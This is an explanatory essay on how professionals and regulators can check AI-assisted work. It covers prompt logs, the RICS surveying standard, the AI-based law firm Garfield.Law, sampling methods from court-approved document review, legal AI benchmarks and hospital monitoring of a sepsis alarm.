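Most rules on AI-assisted work rely on the professional's word that she checked it. Judge Wingate's requirement that staff attach printed copies of cited cases is one of the few that produce something another person can inspect. But a printout shows only that somebody found the case. Fuller records of the work, spot checks, or tests of the tool could provide better evidence.

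### Prompt logs and draft histories

A finished document rarely shows how it was written. In *AI and the Courts*, Lebovits (2026), a New York judge, lists common signs of AI writing, such as very uniform sentence lengths, but warns that they prove nothing and that detection software is notoriously inaccurate. Lebovits thinks the best evidence comes from records of the writing process, such as draft histories, Word file metadata, and logs of AI prompts and responses.

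New York's court administrators can apparently retrieve such logs for the court system's judges and staff. Williams relied on Lebovits, who infers this from Microsoft's statement that the business version of Copilot Chat keeps prompts and responses for audits and lawsuits. Lebovits advises judges to treat their prompts as institutional records, not private notes.

Software creates these logs automatically, so keeping them takes little work, but reading them takes time. Combined with a draft history, a log could show whether a judge had written down her decision before she asked a chatbot about the case, a question that mattered to Colombia's Constitutional Court. These records could also have helped the Argentine appeal court that couldn't tell how much of a robbery ruling was the judge's own reasoning. But a prompt log won't show whether anyone opened the cited cases afterwards, or what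 a person did on a private account. New York has removed ChatGPT from its approved list and blocked it on court-owned devices, but a clerk could still use it on a personal phone.

The logs are also sensitive. A judge might ask the tool for the best argument on each side, and a losing party who saw only one of those prompts could mistake it for bias. Lawyers' prompts can reveal strategy. In *Assini v. Hayward*, a New York court held that a self-represented litigant's prompts were conditionally protected because they were written solely to prepare for litigation. An opponent therefore can't simply demand to see them.

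The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice to solicitors in England and Wales, reminds them that they must be able to justify their decisions. It also tells them to make sure AI systems keep client information no longer than necessary. A complete prompt log would help a solicitor justify her work, but it could leave a client's medical history on a server for years.

A narrower record would avoid most of this problem. For each case in a brief, the lawyer could note who opened it, when and in which database, and summarize the court's decision in one line. For 25 cases, this might add half an hour to the reading, and a colleague could test any entry by opening the case. The record would still need an occasional test, because the lawyer could have AI write the notes too.

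Firms also need to keep the standing instructions they give to AI agents. If a law office tells its agent to send any lease longer than 10 years to a solicitor, and somebody later changes the 10 to 20, the office needs a record of that change. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, point out that rules kept in prompts often have no owner, version history or test record. They call the resulting clean-up work "rule debt". Their paper is theoretical, but the remedy is easy because ordinary software can save each version of an instruction with a name and date.

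Regulators may want to see records from before the work began. Eleonora Dimitrova predicts in Legal Futures' *SRA supervision and AI* (2026) that the SRA will ask firms why they chose a tool and what risks they had identified when they bought it. She regards checking the output as merely reactive. That view undervalues checking, because a well-documented purchase doesn't stop a tool from inventing a case. But the questions she predicts would expose a firm that bought its tool without a reason to trust it.

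### The surveyors' standard

Chartered surveyors already have to keep records of both kinds. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out the binding standard of the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), which took effect on March 9, 2026. It applies worldwide to RICS members and the firms RICS regulates whenever AI has a material impact on a surveying service. Using AI to summarise documents that a surveyor relies on in a report would count.

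Before using such a tool, a firm must assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate way to do the job. It must ask an outside supplier about matters such as the training data and the supplier's liability, and record how much practical testing the tool has had. It must also keep a risk register, which lists what could go wrong, how likely and serious each risk is, and what the firm is doing about it. The people who make decisions about AI must update the register at least every quarter.

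The surveyor must then write down whether she considers the output reliable. Suppose she uses AI to summarise 30 years of maintenance reports on an office block. She might record that she assumed the scans were complete, but doubted the tool had read the handwritten pages correctly and so read those pages herself. She must decide whether the summary is fit for purpose, and a named, qualified surveyor must accept responsibility for using it. If the client asks, the firm must provide written information about the decision.

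This gives an outsider much more to examine than a signature does. The client could check the handwritten pages for a report of subsidence that the surveyor had missed. But the standard requires a judgment about reliability, not a comparison with the source, so a surveyor could write a plausible decision without opening any of the reports.

A firm that automates its work or produces many outputs generally doesn't have to write a decision for each output. It must instead regularly check random samples, which the standard calls "dip samples". Pullinger and Rowlands don't specify how large the samples should be, how often the firm should check them or what error rate should make it stop. Utah's agreement with Doctronic does fix the share of prescription renewals that doctors must check.

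Regular sampling helps a firm notice when a tool gets worse. Suppose a firm produces 400 AI-written property descriptions a month and checks 10 of them, and an update raises the share with errors to 10%. Each month's sample then has about a 65% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The firm has about a 12% chance of finding no errors for two months, during which it would send out about 80 faulty descriptions. Checking 30 a month would cut the chance of finding none in the first month from about 35% to about 4%.

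### An AI-based law firm

The SRA authorised Garfield.Law in May 2025 as the first purely AI-based law firm in England and Wales. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that the regulator spent eight months vetting the firm, and that it charged £2 for a polite reminder and £7.50 for a formal letter before a claim.

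Garfield's system may not propose case law, and the client must approve every step. The SRA also asked for reassurance that the firm had processes to check the quality of its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. Garfield had to supervise claims more closely in the launch phase. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

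Compliance with the ban on case law is unusually easy for an outsider to check, because any letter in which the system cites a case breaks the ban. Quality control is harder to assess because the SRA's announcement doesn't give a sampling rate or an acceptable error rate. Philip Young, Garfield's co-founder, initially checked every output himself, but he told the Law Gazette that this would not be viable if the system took off. He planned to move to a "risk-based sampling approach".

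In April 2026, a lawyer was still checking documents drafted by a language model before Garfield issued them. Young told Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, that lawyers rarely changed anything, and that human review might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". He could be right, since reviewers do harm if they spoil more drafts than they fix. But the lawyers may be changing little because they have stopped reading closely. Garfield could test this by planting errors in some drafts.

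Garfield says its clients have started more than 600 claims and recovered £500,000, according to the Law Gazette. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* describes the sum as money "recovered or resolved", which may include disputes that ended without full payment. In May 2026 a freelancer who had used Garfield won £7,000 at trial, where a human barrister represented her. The court did not publish the judgment. These results do not show how often the system made errors, such as wrongly telling a client that they had no claim. A client who was told this might never find out that it was wrong.

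### How courts came to accept software-assisted document review

Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side hands over relevant documents, is where lawyers have the most experience of proving that software works. In a large case, one company may have millions of emails. Junior lawyers used to read them all or search for keywords. Software can instead learn from examples that lawyers have marked as relevant or irrelevant, then rank the rest by likely relevance.

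Peck (2012) appears to have been the first judge to approve this method, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al*. Five women were suing an advertising group and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, for sex discrimination. MSL had about three million electronic documents and wanted to review and hand over only the 40,000 that the software ranked highest. MSL estimated that this would cost $5 per document, or $200,000. At that price, reviewing all three million would have cost about $15 million.

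Judge Andrew Peck refused to fix the cut-off in advance, because nobody yet knew how many relevant documents would fall below it. The process he approved began with a random sample of 2,399 documents. The standard formula for the size of such a sample is:

n = z²p(1 − p) / e²

Here z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, e is the margin of error (2 percentage points), and p is the share of relevant documents. Setting p at 0.5 gives the largest sample, 2,401, and adjusting for the size of the collection reduces it to 2,399.

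Senior lawyers marked these documents and others found by keyword, and the software learned from their decisions. MSL planned seven rounds of corrections, with at least 500 documents in each. It would then check 2,399 documents chosen at random from those the software had discarded. MSL agreed to show the women's lawyers every document it looked at during this process, including the irrelevant ones, unless it was privileged (legally protected from disclosure).

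The other side could therefore dispute the labels as well as the result. The women's lawyers still objected to the final plan, but they didn't have to rely on MSL's account of how it had trained the software. Peck had written that he might care less about the science inside the "black box" than about whether the software found relevant documents with high recall and precision. Recall here is the share of relevant documents found, not the share of errors found, and precision is the share of selected documents that are relevant.

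Suppose software sorts 100,000 emails, and lawyers then check random samples from both piles:

| | Emails | Sampled | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the software | 12,000 | 500 | 400 | 9,600 |
| Discarded by the software | 88,000 | 2,200 | 22 | 880 |

Precision is 400 out of 500, or 80%. The software found about 9,600 of an estimated 10,480 relevant emails, so recall is about 92%. The sample of discarded emails could by chance have included somewhat more or fewer relevant ones, so the true recall is probably between 88% and 95%. At $5 an email, the two samples cost $13,500, compared with $500,000 for reading everything.

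The method works less well for rare documents. If MSL checked 2,399 discarded documents and found nothing relevant, as many as 3,700 relevant ones could still plausibly remain among nearly three million, and one of them could be the email that proves the case. Peck accepted this kind of risk because the aim was to do significantly better than the alternatives at much lower cost, not to be perfect.

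### Why drafting is harder to measure

Williams identifies three features that made document review measurable. The software sorts a fixed set of documents, people can establish the right answer for a sample at reasonable cost, and the law requires a good rate rather than perfection. A party that hands over 92% of the relevant emails may have done enough, but the same rate is not enough in a lawyer's brief, where it would mean two invented cases alongside 23 real ones.

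Establishing the right answer for a brief also takes a lot of work. A lawyer can mark an email as relevant in a minute, but checking a brief for omissions can mean repeating the research. Two good lawyers might also write different briefs on the same facts, so a tester can't simply compare the AI's draft with a reference answer.

Parts of drafting can be tested on a sample, much as lawyers test the review of emails. A tester can count the citations in a sample of briefs that aren't real and the quotations that don't match their sources, because these errors are clear-cut. The test would show much less about whether the arguments were good.

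### Shared tests for legal AI

Williams proposes that computer scientists and lawyers build a shared testing system for the rest. It would report how often a tool makes each kind of error on each kind of task, such as misquoting a case in a brief. Users would decide what error rate they could accept.

The system would include benchmarks, which are public sets of tasks with reference answers. One existing legal benchmark, LegalBench, has 162 tasks, but it measures skills such as recognising a type of contract clause. A lawyer can't use it to estimate how often a tool will fail on a full brief, and few public benchmarks would resemble her own cases.

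Williams therefore also wants test kits that people can run on private data. A legal aid office could load 100 closed eviction cases that its lawyers had already summarised correctly. The kit would run the AI tool on the same files and list its errors, such as a missed deadline in four files and a wrong name in two. It would record the tool's version and the type of file with each result, because a tool that works well on clean text may make more mistakes on a 500-page scan. The files could stay in the office if the tool ran there.

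The kit would save the office from designing its own test, but somebody would still have to prepare the correct summaries. Scoring is also difficult, because software that counts matching words may give a high score to a summary with a legal mistake, and a second AI model used as a judge would itself need testing. Williams considers human judgment the most reliable method and the hardest to scale up. He also warns that testers who see only a tool's outputs will miss some of its failures, so the true error rate may be higher than they measure.

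Nobody has built this system yet, and Williams doesn't estimate its cost or settle who should maintain the reference answers. Document review is a somewhat encouraging precedent, because computer scientists and lawyers developed its methods together and the whole profession could use them.

### What hospitals can learn after deployment

Hospitals can often measure a tool's errors during ordinary use because they find out what happened to the patient. If a sepsis alarm doesn't go off and the patient develops sepsis the next day, the hospital's records show both. In a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Wong and colleagues checked a widely used sepsis alarm against the records of 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The alarm missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it went off in 18% of all stays.

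A law firm has no equivalent, because the outcome of a case doesn't show whether the brief was good. Opponents and judges report some fabricated citations, but nobody routinely records which tool and version produced them. By contrast, American makers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, though that duty doesn't cover the decision support software that Congress exempted from the device rules.

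Medical monitoring has its own weaknesses. If an alarm correctly predicts that a patient will get worse and the doctor treats him in time, he may recover, and the alarm will look false in the records. Outcomes are much less informative about AI-written notes, because a patient may recover even if the note left out an allergy. To check the notes, a hospital would have to compare a sample of them with recordings of the visits, which takes about as much work as a lawyer's sample of contracts and raises similar confidentiality problems.

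### Cost, paperwork and ageing tests

Most of these methods would cost small practices more relative to their size. RICS's *Response to consultation on the Responsible use of AI professional standard* (2025) reports that 61% of respondents thought the draft standard's expectations were achievable and 64% said they could adopt it. Many comments were requests for guidance and practical tools, and some were objections to the paperwork, particularly for small firms. Respondents estimated that they would need between 21 hours and two years to comply, most commonly three to six months. RICS kept the main requirements and promised sole traders a summary.

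Sampling also favours large firms because the number of checks needed grows little as the number of summaries rises. Suppose an AI tool gets a tenth of its summaries wrong. A firm with 5,000 summaries would have to check only 22 of them (less than half a percent) for a 90% chance of finding at least one error. A sole practitioner with 60 summaries would have to check 19, or nearly a third, for the same chance. She would gain most from shared tests, because she could use error rates that others had measured, as long as their documents resembled hers.

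A more serious worry is that people will keep records only for show. Williams raises this about written policies, and a surveyor could likewise copy one reliability decision into 200 files, changing only the address. RICS rejected a proposal for outside audits as too costly, and its working group saw the records as a tool for consistency "rather than for auditing purposes". Clients can ask for the information, but many won't know what to ask.

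RICS could deter this without a full audit. Its staff could pick five of the surveyor's 200 decisions at random and ask her to show the documents she relied on. If she had invented 50 of the 200, they would have about a 77% chance of picking at least one invented decision. A court could do much the same by choosing three cases from a brief and asking the lawyer at the hearing what each one decided. A lawyer who had read them could answer in a few minutes.

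Tests of AI tools go out of date. Vendors can change a model without changing its name, and a tool that hasn't changed may start giving wrong answers after a court overrules an old case. Williams cites a proposal for a benchmark that testers rerun every quarter. *ARISMA* (2026), guidelines for researchers who use AI to review scientific studies, instead requires them to rerun their benchmark whenever the model, the instructions, the selection criteria or the collection of documents changes, and to keep a dated log of the results.

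Retesting after every update seems the better rule for professional work, because a quarterly test could leave a firm relying on an untested version for almost three months. But it works only if vendors announce their updates, and ideally they would keep the old version available until customers had tested the new one. Rerunning a test takes little work when software can score the answers, for example by checking whether citations exist. A legal aid office whose lawyers have to read 100 new summaries after every update would probably stop testing, unless a group of offices shared the work.
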